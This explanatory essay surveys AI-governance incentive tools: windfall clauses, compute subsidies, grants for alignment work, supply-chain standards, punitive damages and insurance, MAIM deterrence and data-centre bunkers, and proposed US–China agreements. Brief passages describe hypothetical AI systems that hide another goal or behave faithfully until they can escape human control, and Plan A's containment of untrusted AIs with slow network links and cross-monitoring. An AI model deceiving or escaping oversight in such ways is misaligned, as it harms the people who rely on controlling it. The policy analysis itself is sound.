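O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020, under which AI firms promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so a team that is behind has less reason to cut safety to win.

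How well this works depends on firms' "donation enmity", which is 0 if a firm values donated money as much as money it keeps, and 1 if it thinks donating the prize is as bad as a disaster.

In the earlier example, team A led by 0.3, enmity was 0.5, and A won with a safety level of 0.6. Now suppose both teams pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2. A safe victory is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 to the winner and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 to the loser. To beat a fully safe A, B would have to cut its safety below 0.7, so trying to win would be worth less than 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. B prefers the 0.65 it gets by losing to a safe A, so A can be fully safe. A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and B's from 0.3 to 0.65. A pledge of about 45% would have been enough to make A fully safe.

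Firms can gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous, because they give away part of a prize that a disaster would probably have destroyed. If the winner's safety would otherwise be 0.6, the winner gains from a suitable clause at any donation enmity up to 0.625.

The pledge can fail in several ways. A leader whose lead exceeds its enmity is already fully safe, so it only loses by signing. If the pledge bound only some firms, the signatories would have a reason to wait for everyone else, so in the model it takes effect only when all competitors have signed. One foreign lab or state project could therefore block it.

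The winner might also break its promise. In the model, firms that learn their position during the race seldom prefer having no clause. But after the race, the winner no longer has rivals to reassure, and it may be rich and powerful enough to resist a court.

One practical advantage of a Windfall Clause over most alternatives is that nobody has to judge how safe a developer is. Auditors would still have to find the profits, and a firm could try to report lower profits by spending the money on more compute.

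### When cheaper compute buys speed

A government might instead make compute cheaper, hoping that developers use some of it for safety. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, *p*, improves its chance of winning. Safety, *s*, is the odds that it avoids a disaster:

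*p* = *B* × (performance compute)^β

*s* = *A* × (safety compute)^α × *p*^(−θ)

α and β show how quickly each kind of work improves with compute, and θ shows how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large safety tax.

For example, a developer might have odds of 4 to 1 against a disaster, or an 80% chance of safety, with α and β both equal to 0.5. Compute becomes cheaper, and the developer doubles its use of both kinds. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1, or 83%. If θ is 2, they worsen to about 2.8 to 1, or 74%, even though the developer is using twice as much compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that, among identical competitors, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, so a tax on compute would make development safer in that case.

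It is hard to say which case applies. Jensen and colleagues mention an experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved with size at similar rates, but it tested chatbots from 2022. Controlling a system that can do its own AI research may get harder much faster.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can put its cheap compute into safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. The result also requires that the developer cares about winning but not about how soon it wins, and a government would have to be willing to create a near-monopoly.

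When θ is moderately high, a more modest subsidy that halves one developer's price is better given to the more productive developer, because helping the one behind closes the gap and makes both cut corners. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is best.

Subsidising the more cautious of two developers can reduce safety. If one developer thinks safety is hard and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, helping the cautious one is better, as long as only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views differ only a little, helping the cautious one often reduces safety. If one developer is more cautious because it has more to lose from a disaster, subsidising its less cautious rival is often better. A reckless developer cuts safety sharply when it is falling behind, but is under less pressure to do so when it is comfortably ahead. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many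 parameter values but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions.

### Paying for relabelled product work

Jensen and colleagues note that compute has a dual use, so a funder who subsidises it can't be sure that it goes to safety. Subsidising only alignment work would not fully solve this, because that work can also serve purposes other than safety. For example, training a model on human feedback can make it refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions better, and customers will pay for the latter.

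Suppose a government refunds 30% of what labs spend on alignment. A lab spends $100 million on research into whether its models are deceiving it and $400 million on making its chatbot polite and reliable. It reports the whole $500 million as alignment and receives $150 million for work it would have done anyway. Every further dollar it spends on the chatbot gets it another 30 cents. The refund therefore subsidizes product development, and in Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidizing performance work is dangerous when θ is high.

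The lab may not have lied, since much of the $400 million does make the chatbot safer in some sense. If the government refunded only increases over last year's spending, it would stop paying for old work, but the lab could still relabel a little more each year. Funding researchers outside the labs, or paying for published results that other researchers can check, would make relabelling harder. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in exchange for cheaper compute. The funder would then have to measure how safe a system is, which is at least closer than spending to what it wants to buy.

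### What customers will pay for

Businesses that use AI already have some reason to pay for safety. A travel agency will lose some customers if its chatbot gives them bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one upstream provider that sells access to a language model to several competing downstream firms. The provider first invests in safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. The downstream firms bear the cost of accidents.

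Each firm has a target for the total safety of its product and makes up whatever the provider doesn't supply. Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and an accident rate that halves when safety data double, the target is about 53% above that level under Tsoy's formulas.

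The provider tends to invest too little because its training benefits every firm, but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose it captures half the gain from each deal and charges by subscription, and its training data is worth only its square root when firms apply the model to their own tasks. While the firms are still topping up, the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off paying it to invest more, but each bargains alone.

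This division of labour affects what regulation can achieve:

- **A minimum standard for finished products** has no effect below the firms' own target. Above it, safety rises and profits fall, and firms may give up using the model if the standard is too strict.
- **A minimum standard for the provider's model** lets the firms do less themselves. Total safety rises only if the standard is higher than the level they would have reached anyway. A moderate standard can still save the industry money, because the provider trains the model once for everyone.
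- **Fines for accidents** raise the target. In the example above, doubling the part of accident costs that training can prevent raises it by about 41%. Fines also reduce profits and may slow adoption.
- **Subsidies** have to reach the right party. While firms are topping up, only a subsidy to them increases total safety. If the provider already does all the safety training, only a subsidy to the provider does.

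Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms. New liability for the provider increases investment if training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly lowers everyone's profits and can reduce investment.

In an earlier model with one provider and one firm, Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules can lower investment. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of downstream competition and bargaining.

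Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. In finding that downstream firms overinvest, Tsoy compares their spending with industry profit, which leaves out harm to the public. The model is most convincing for faults that customers notice. If an AI system behaved well for years while pursuing some other goal, it would cause no accidents in that time, and no travel agency would pay extra for a system without that flaw.

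### Liability for more than a firm can pay

Tort law, under which people sue for harm, could charge developers for risks that customers ignore. In Gan's model, making labs bear the hazard they create more than halved the probability of catastrophe. But Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, sees two obstacles in US law. The first is that an injured person normally has to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count. Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. The second, harder obstacle is that the worst disasters would bankrupt any company or leave no working courts.

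Suppose a firm with assets of $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can't lose more than its assets, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion. A precaution costing $2 billion would halve the risk. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the firm's expected liability by only $0.25 billion, so the firm doesn't take the precaution.

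Weil proposes collecting damages after a near miss, before a catastrophe happens. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a near miss as a case in which an AI system is found to be misaligned without causing a catastrophe, and its developer can still reprogram it or shut it down. Courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation, to cover the risk the firm took of causing harm it could never have paid for. According to Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for the amount developers expect to pay to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

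Suppose the model also has a 25% chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of harm, and the same precaution would halve that chance too. The uncollectable part of the expected harm is 1% of $950 billion, or $9.5 billion. A court would have to award $38 billion in punitive damages for a near miss to recover this, because near misses happen only a quarter of the time. The firm's expected liability then rises to $10.25 billion, the full expected harm. The precaution now saves the firm about $5.1 billion, so it is worth buying.

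The calculation depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, punitive damages would be $3.8 billion, and the precaution would save the firm about $0.85 billion, too little to justify spending $2 billion on it. In a LawAI commentary, Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk, including a subsidy, relies at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but a court has to turn its estimate into a sum of money for a particular firm, so the estimate has to be more precise.

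US law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is more likely to make this change. A statute could also set in advance what developers would owe, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

### Rare near misses and compulsory insurance

If near misses are rare, the damages have to be larger, and the firm may be unable to pay those as well. At a 5% chance of a near miss, the court in the example would need to award $190 billion, but the firm has only $50 billion. Its expected liability would therefore be only $3 billion. Buying the precaution would save it $1.5 billion, which is again too little to make the purchase worthwhile.

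Compulsory insurance could fill the gap. If the law required $200 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $250 billion, and the necessary punitive damages would fall to $150 billion. The firm and its insurer together would again face an expected bill of about $10 billion and save about $5 billion by taking the precaution, so the insurer would have reason to insist on it. Weil proposes requiring more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a system before training or deploying it, which is meant to restrain leaders who underestimate the risk or expect few near misses.

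Insurers probably would not offer one firm $200 billion of cover for a risk they have never seen. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which rival firms would jointly pay the damages that one of them could not. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its compute and AI revenue. Five firms like the one in the example could raise $250 billion between them.

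This would give each firm a reason to watch the others, but it has two weaknesses. If the formula used only compute and revenue, a firm that doubled its alignment research would still owe the same share. Sharing also makes a firm pay for disasters it had no part in. Tan's cancellation effect applies to that part of the cost, because a loss that a firm bears whether or not it deploys gives it no reason to wait.

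A deeper objection is that the most dangerous systems may give no warning. Noema's article describes an AI system that serves its users faithfully until it can escape human control. Weil accepts that punitive damages would work poorly if near misses were rare, or if AI companies' leaders expected them to be. Insurance is only a partial answer. An insurer, like the developer, pays nothing for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make a claim, so if it also expects no near misses, it has little reason to charge a high premium. Insurance therefore helps most with disasters that are very large but survivable, and with developers who are more optimistic than their insurers.

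Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would limit punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. If a developer could prevent an accident most cheaply with a filter that left the model's goals unchanged, it would owe little or no punitive damages for that accident. Courts would need technical evidence about which fixes also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and researchers don't yet have reliable tests for this.

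Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems, because their findings could help someone sue them. Society depends on developers for much of this knowledge, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, in advance, that developers are investigating risks properly.

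*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil may be right that no other policy instrument targets harm to third parties as directly. But courts can price only the risks that somebody has looked for, so liability would probably work better if inspectors had already required developers to test for risks.

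| Instrument | Payoff it changes | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for unsafe work | Makes cutting corners slower or more expensive | Slow useful work if the risk is low, and need someone to detect unsafe work |
| Rewards for safe work | Makes caution faster or cheaper | Firms accept the help and give none |
| Windfall Clause | Narrows the gap between winning and losing | One competitor refuses to sign, or the winner breaks its promise |
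| Cheaper compute for everyone | Lowers the price of both safety and performance | Buys speed if safety gets harder quickly as performance rises |
| Compute subsidy for one developer | Gives it a lead, so it can afford caution | Can intensify the race if it is too small or goes to the wrong developer |
| Grants for alignment | Lowers the price of alignment research | Pay for relabelled product work |
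| Safety standards and fines in the supply chain | Makes unsafe products more expensive to sell | Miss dangers that cause no accidents until it is too late |
| Punitive damages after near misses | Charges for catastrophic risk before the catastrophe | No near miss occurs, or the court misjudges the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | Adds an insurer that loses money if the developer is careless | Insurers can't cover the largest losses and have no reason to price extinction |
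| Shared liability among rivals | Makes each firm pay for others' disasters | Charges cautious firms too, and may measure size instead of safety |

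## Deterrence theory and the motive to hide or harden compute

A state that fears a rival's AI project may threaten to damage it, since no court can fine a foreign government for developing AI too fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM is meant to stop any state from gaining lasting dominance through superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But a state that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to bury or hide them, which could make its rivals more likely to attack.

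### The threat and its conditions

A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and losing control of the system could bring disaster on everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would therefore sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would have little reason to start one.

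The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, and starting with the mildest gives the other side a chance to back down. A rival might begin by secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that these strikes might hit power supplies as well as chips. The most severe attacks would target assets unrelated to AI.

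Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so the threat can deter even if the victim would never find out who attacked. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that strikes first expects a devastating strike in return. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls MAIM's approach deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment would instead leave a state worse off even if its project succeeded.

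Hendrycks and colleagues set several conditions for a stable standoff. Each state should know how its rivals would respond to a given step, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. Inspections should help states tell data centres used in a bid for dominance from those that run consumer services. States should also formally agree not to fortify their sites, because the threat of attack deters rivals only while the sites remain vulnerable. Barnett and Scher cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, since it limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

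### From threat to bunker

An example with made-up numbers shows how the threat of attack can defeat its own purpose by giving a state a reason to bury its data centre. The state has an AI project worth 100 to it. An attack would disable an open data centre 90% of the time but a buried one only 30% of the time, and burying it costs 20. If the state puts the chance of an attack at 40%, the open site is worth 64 on average and the buried one 68 after the cost of burial, so the state buries it.

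The state's rival sees the digging, can no longer tell what the site is for, and becomes more willing to attack. If the chance of an attack rises to 70%, the buried site is worth 59, less than the open site was worth at the start. Moving the chips back above ground wouldn't help, because an open site is worth only 37 while the rival remains this fearful. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response can leave both worse off.

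The rival also has a reason to act sooner. An attack succeeds 90% of the time during construction, but only 30% of the time afterwards. If the rival thinks it may ever need to attack, it does better to strike while workers are still digging, even without evidence of a dangerous project.

An owner can also disperse its chips across more sites, which makes it harder for a rival to be sure it has found them all. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on different kinds of chips run by different organisations would probably also be only partly effective.

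Concealment protects a site best, because a rival can't attack a site it can't find, but it also leaves the rival with the least information. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes a "preemptive spiral" in which each side plans to attack first because it expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough.

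How likely fear is to lead to an attack depends partly on how AI improves. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a nation that is permanently behind and must choose between attacking the leader's AI programme and waiting. If more compute brings gradual gains, the nation loses more by attacking than by waiting. If it brings abrupt gains that could decide a conflict, attacking becomes more attractive. Hidden compute weakens a nation's belief that it has time to respond, and Pruet and colleagues say that a nation with that belief is less likely to strike first.

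For now, burying a leading AI project would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that defending them would take resources away from competing. But Pruet and colleagues say that advances inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to see from outside. Barnett and Scher warn that rivals might get little notice if a small amount of extra training could give an existing model a dangerous capability. Hiding dangerous work therefore probably becomes easier as it needs less compute.

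### Why a bunker says little about its owner's intentions

A state may protect a data centre because it fears theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities for national security work that could protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. These facilities would divide each system into isolated parts, let data cross some links in only one direction, and restrict who can enter. The same measures would keep out the spies that rivals rely on to watch for a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher's condition for a stable standoff is that security should be weak enough for rival states to see in. Such a facility would not meet that condition unless its owner admitted inspectors.

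Chip purchases are ambiguous too. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

A buried data centre is stronger evidence that a state is seeking dominance when a peaceful state would be less likely to build one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is seeking dominance. It expects a rival seeking dominance to bury a data centre with 90% probability, and a peaceful rival to do so with 30% probability. If it finds a buried data centre, it should raise its estimate to 25%. If threats of sabotage raise a peaceful rival's probability of digging to 60%, the same discovery should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If an agreement cuts that probability to 5%, the estimate should rise to about 67%.

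Threats of attack make fortification more common, even among peaceful states, and so weaker evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival has amply confirmed its belligerent intentions if it hardens its project after ignoring demands for transparency and several rounds of escalation. Refusing inspections is stronger evidence than fortification alone. But a peaceful state might refuse them because its rivals would learn exactly where to strike, and each round of escalation would give it another reason to fortify.

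### Agreements against secret and fortified sites

Barnett and Scher of MIRI argue that early agreements against secrecy may be critical, because states might otherwise never trust that other states have no undetectable projects. If the major powers began tracking every AI chip immediately, a secret data centre would become much less likely. Delay would make tracking less useful, since inspectors would have to work out where older chips had gone.

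They also mention an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, but only as an example in a list of research questions, and they don't say how it would work.

Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as a bunker. A limit on depth, or on the thickness of rock and concrete above the chips, would be easy to measure, but a state could comply and still protect an open site with missile defences. A rule that every site must remain vulnerable to a particular weapon would close this loophole, but states would have to reveal what their weapons and defences can do. Depth is also an incomplete measure of protection, because a buried site may still depend on power lines and cooling equipment at the surface.

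Inspectors could measure declared sites, and satellites might spot large excavations. An undeclared bunker, like any other hidden compute, would have to be found first, and the odds of that are uncertain. Submarines would be even harder to inspect. Pruet and colleagues note that the deterrent value of nuclear-armed submarines depends on their being hard to detect, so navies would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors track or board them.

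A ban would also have to leave room for ordinary security. The measures an owner might take have different effects on what rivals can see and what they can stop:

| Measure | What it protects against | What rivals can still see | What rivals can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and vetted staff | Theft, terrorism and sabotage by insiders | Less through spies, as much through inspections | Physical strikes still work |
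| Isolated networks and one-way data links | Hacking and theft of models | Less through hacking, as much through inspections | Cyberattacks become harder, but strikes still work |
| Spare capacity at several declared sites | Accidents and power cuts | Everything, but with more places to check | One strike does less damage |
| Deep burial | Missiles and bombs | The excavation, but less of the activity inside | Strikes may fail |
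| A secret location | Any attacker who needs to find the site | Almost nothing, unless chip records reveal it | Almost nothing until they find it |

A ban limited to deep burial and secret locations would remove little protection against thieves or accidents. Terrorists seldom have weapons that only deep rock can stop. But if owners kept strong network security, inspections would have to provide the information that rivals now get by spying.

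Such a ban removes protection against other states. Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, so an owner that gave up its bunkers would have to trust its rivals' judgment. Its data centres would also be exposed in a war that began for other reasons, when its armed forces might depend on them. An agreement might gain more support if it specified who decides that a breach has occurred and what the others may then do. Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down, is one attempt to settle this in advance.

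### Can rivals see what they need to see?

Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough for MAIM to work. They might watch chips and data centres but miss better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American ones. A breakthrough might also happen faster than spies can report it. Intelligence agencies would have to follow many sites across many labs, and a state could spread false information to appear further behind than it was.

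Spying can itself cause escalation, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. Misjudging a rival could also be disastrous, because a state may start a conflict over a threat that doesn't exist or miss a real project and lose its chance to stop it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect their proposed inspections and communication to reduce these risks. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that states would leave each other alone without MAIM. It is a less convincing defence of making threats before inspections exist, because the threats give states more reason to hide compute.

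MIRI finds a related problem in the claim that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. A state has to know when to carry out its threat, but it may be unable to tell without the inspections it is demanding. It could threaten unrelated assets until the rival lets inspectors in, but states tend to resist such blackmail, and the threatening state would have to scrutinize any information it got this way very closely.

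### Where is the red line?

A red line is the point at which a state says it will respond. MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence, and the first is that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line. States must also be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state needs both the ability and the will to act. The harm it threatens must outweigh what the other side would gain, and the other side must respond to harms and benefits.

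One red line Hendrycks has proposed is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this may be too late, since some researchers think an intelligence explosion could happen too fast for any response. The boundary is also gradual. If AI systems take over a little more of the research each month, no single month clearly justifies an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is an obvious red line. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers could identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

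Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line can be vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. If talks fail, mild sabotage can show that a line has been crossed.

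The cyberattack comparison only partly supports them. A country whose power grid fails knows about it at once, even if its threshold for retaliation is vague. Automated research happens inside a data centre, so a rival may be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it. MIRI would move the line to something easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centres. That would give more warning but also delay some of the benefits of AI.

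### How much sabotage would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI project, because the state would lose the project whether it gave it up or rivals sabotaged it.

The earlier formula for when cheating pays, (*G* − *C*)/(*G* + *L*), can also estimate how often sabotage must succeed to deter a state from racing. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, a failed attempt loses 10, and giving up brings nothing. Sabotage then has to succeed about 91% of the time. If a state that gives up receives AI services worth 40, a success rate of about 55% is enough. Threats would therefore work much better alongside benefit sharing, a combination that MIRI also considers promising.

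A success rate of 91% looks hard to achieve. MIRI expects sabotage mainly to cause delays, since developers can resume training from a saved version of a model. A state that needed a stronger threat might have to attack assets beyond AI, with a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to continue, because it could slow the rival down, steer it away from the riskiest methods, and force it to spend money on protecting its project. The last benefit conflicts with their own warning that a secretive, heavily hardened race would invite panic. If rivals respond to the threat by building bunkers, it may delay them for a while but make their projects harder to monitor later.

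### Protection as a way to calm a race

Some more recent proposals would make AI projects harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the systems and infrastructure behind AI more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances, over threats of preventive war.

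This is nearly the reverse of MAIM's advice to keep projects vulnerable. The disagreement depends on what a surviving AI project would let its owner do. During the Cold War, protecting missiles in silos and submarines reduced the benefit of striking first, but did not by itself give their owner control of its rival. A protected data centre also makes a first strike less useful, but it lets its owner keep developing the technology that the rival fears. Resilience should calm both sides if developing the technology first brings only a modest advantage, but if it could bring lasting dominance, the side that is behind may decide to attack before the protection is complete.

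### Whether racing is in a state's interest at all

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any state's interest, including the likely winner's. They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

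They reply that these payoffs understate the dangers. Racing makes misaligned AI more likely and can lead rivals to start a war to prevent one state from gaining dominance. The winner may also gain less control over the losers than advocates of racing expect.

The effect on incentives can be large. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each state that races causes 1.5 units of harm to both states. Mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each, but racing alone now brings only 2.5. If both race, each gets −1, while a state that holds back against a racing rival gets −1.5. Each state now does best by matching its rival's choice. If it is unsure what its rival will do, it does better by holding back when it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 50%.

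Hidden compute matters a lot in this version because it can push a state's suspicion above that level even when the rival is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think states can influence what their opponents do. They recommend cooperation above all and leave room for carefully designed deterrence. Inspections would support both. Threats are riskier because, although they make racing less attractive, they can also persuade a cautious rival to hide its chips.

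### Reasoning without a recorded case

There is no public record of one AI power deterring another by threatening its data centres. Deterrence theory can still expose gaps in a proposal, such as a threat that depends on inspections nobody has agreed to. It can also identify the facts that matter most, including how much of a project would survive an attack and how a government would interpret a rival's bunker, but it can't supply them. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will affect it.

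Years without an attack would be hard to interpret. Deterrence might be working, no project might have come close enough to alarm anyone, or the sabotage might have been covert. MIRI suggests studying why governments have not gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage, and what would lead them to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear sites such as Osirak and Fordow show how governments behave when a rival can strike their facilities, but uranium enrichment gives inspectors a clearer threshold than AI research does.

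## Proposed agreements that would make cheating unprofitable

An agreement can reward states for complying as well as punish them for cheating. Two proposals set out detailed terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would let AI improve at a controlled pace and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Both would begin with the United States and China and add other countries later, and neither relies on the two governments trusting each other.

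### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could continue to use existing models.

Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Governments would therefore find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather both into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

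If an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a group of 16 reaches 10²² operations in about 18 days but needs roughly five years to reach 10²⁴. Reaching 10²⁴ in 30 days would take almost 1,000 chips, or about 60 such groups working together. Owners of small groups could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but breaking the main prohibition would take a much larger operation.

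At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips to tell whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually make inspections less intrusive.

Better algorithms could undermine the limit, because they let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations. The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments could interview them and set up whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had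 done forbidden research.

If a state broke the agreement openly, inspections couldn't stop it. Members would respond with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the state's project. They would also keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from states outside the agreement, so a state couldn't easily stay in the AI race by refusing to sign.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition for ending it is that alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and experts agree their methods would work on superintelligence. This condition would give members that want more advanced AI a reason to invest in alignment, since a developer could no longer build it first by skipping alignment work.

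### Plan A's terms

Plan A is a story about what governments should do, with supplements on how they could do it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains its main terms in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would order the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. The two countries would also trace existing chips and move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres where each country's auditors could inspect the other's chips.

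The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the project's director Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the cost at less than $10 billion initially, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 says that all new training would stop while the two governments negotiated.

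When training resumed, companies would have to publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this "total research transparency" to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices, and let lagging companies and countries catch up. Gan's model, in which publishing every finding immediately removed the race, gives the idea some support.

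Transparency probably wouldn't slow research enough by itself, because a company could still profit from being the first to use its own discovery. A comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, as agreeing that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators. Regulators could ban a published method if they thought it too dangerous.

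Publication also lets a covert project copy new algorithms. Plan A therefore gets most of its progress from adding compute, since a covert project can't copy a data centre.

Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, the countries would stop raising it and put billions of copies to work on alignment. Because the plan doesn't assume that these systems can be trusted, they would run in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them. In the scenario the pause ends around 2040, but it could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

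Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the income from AI. In the scenario, each American also receives a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. These rewards depend on extremely fast economic growth, so complying would be worth much less if growth were closer to normal.

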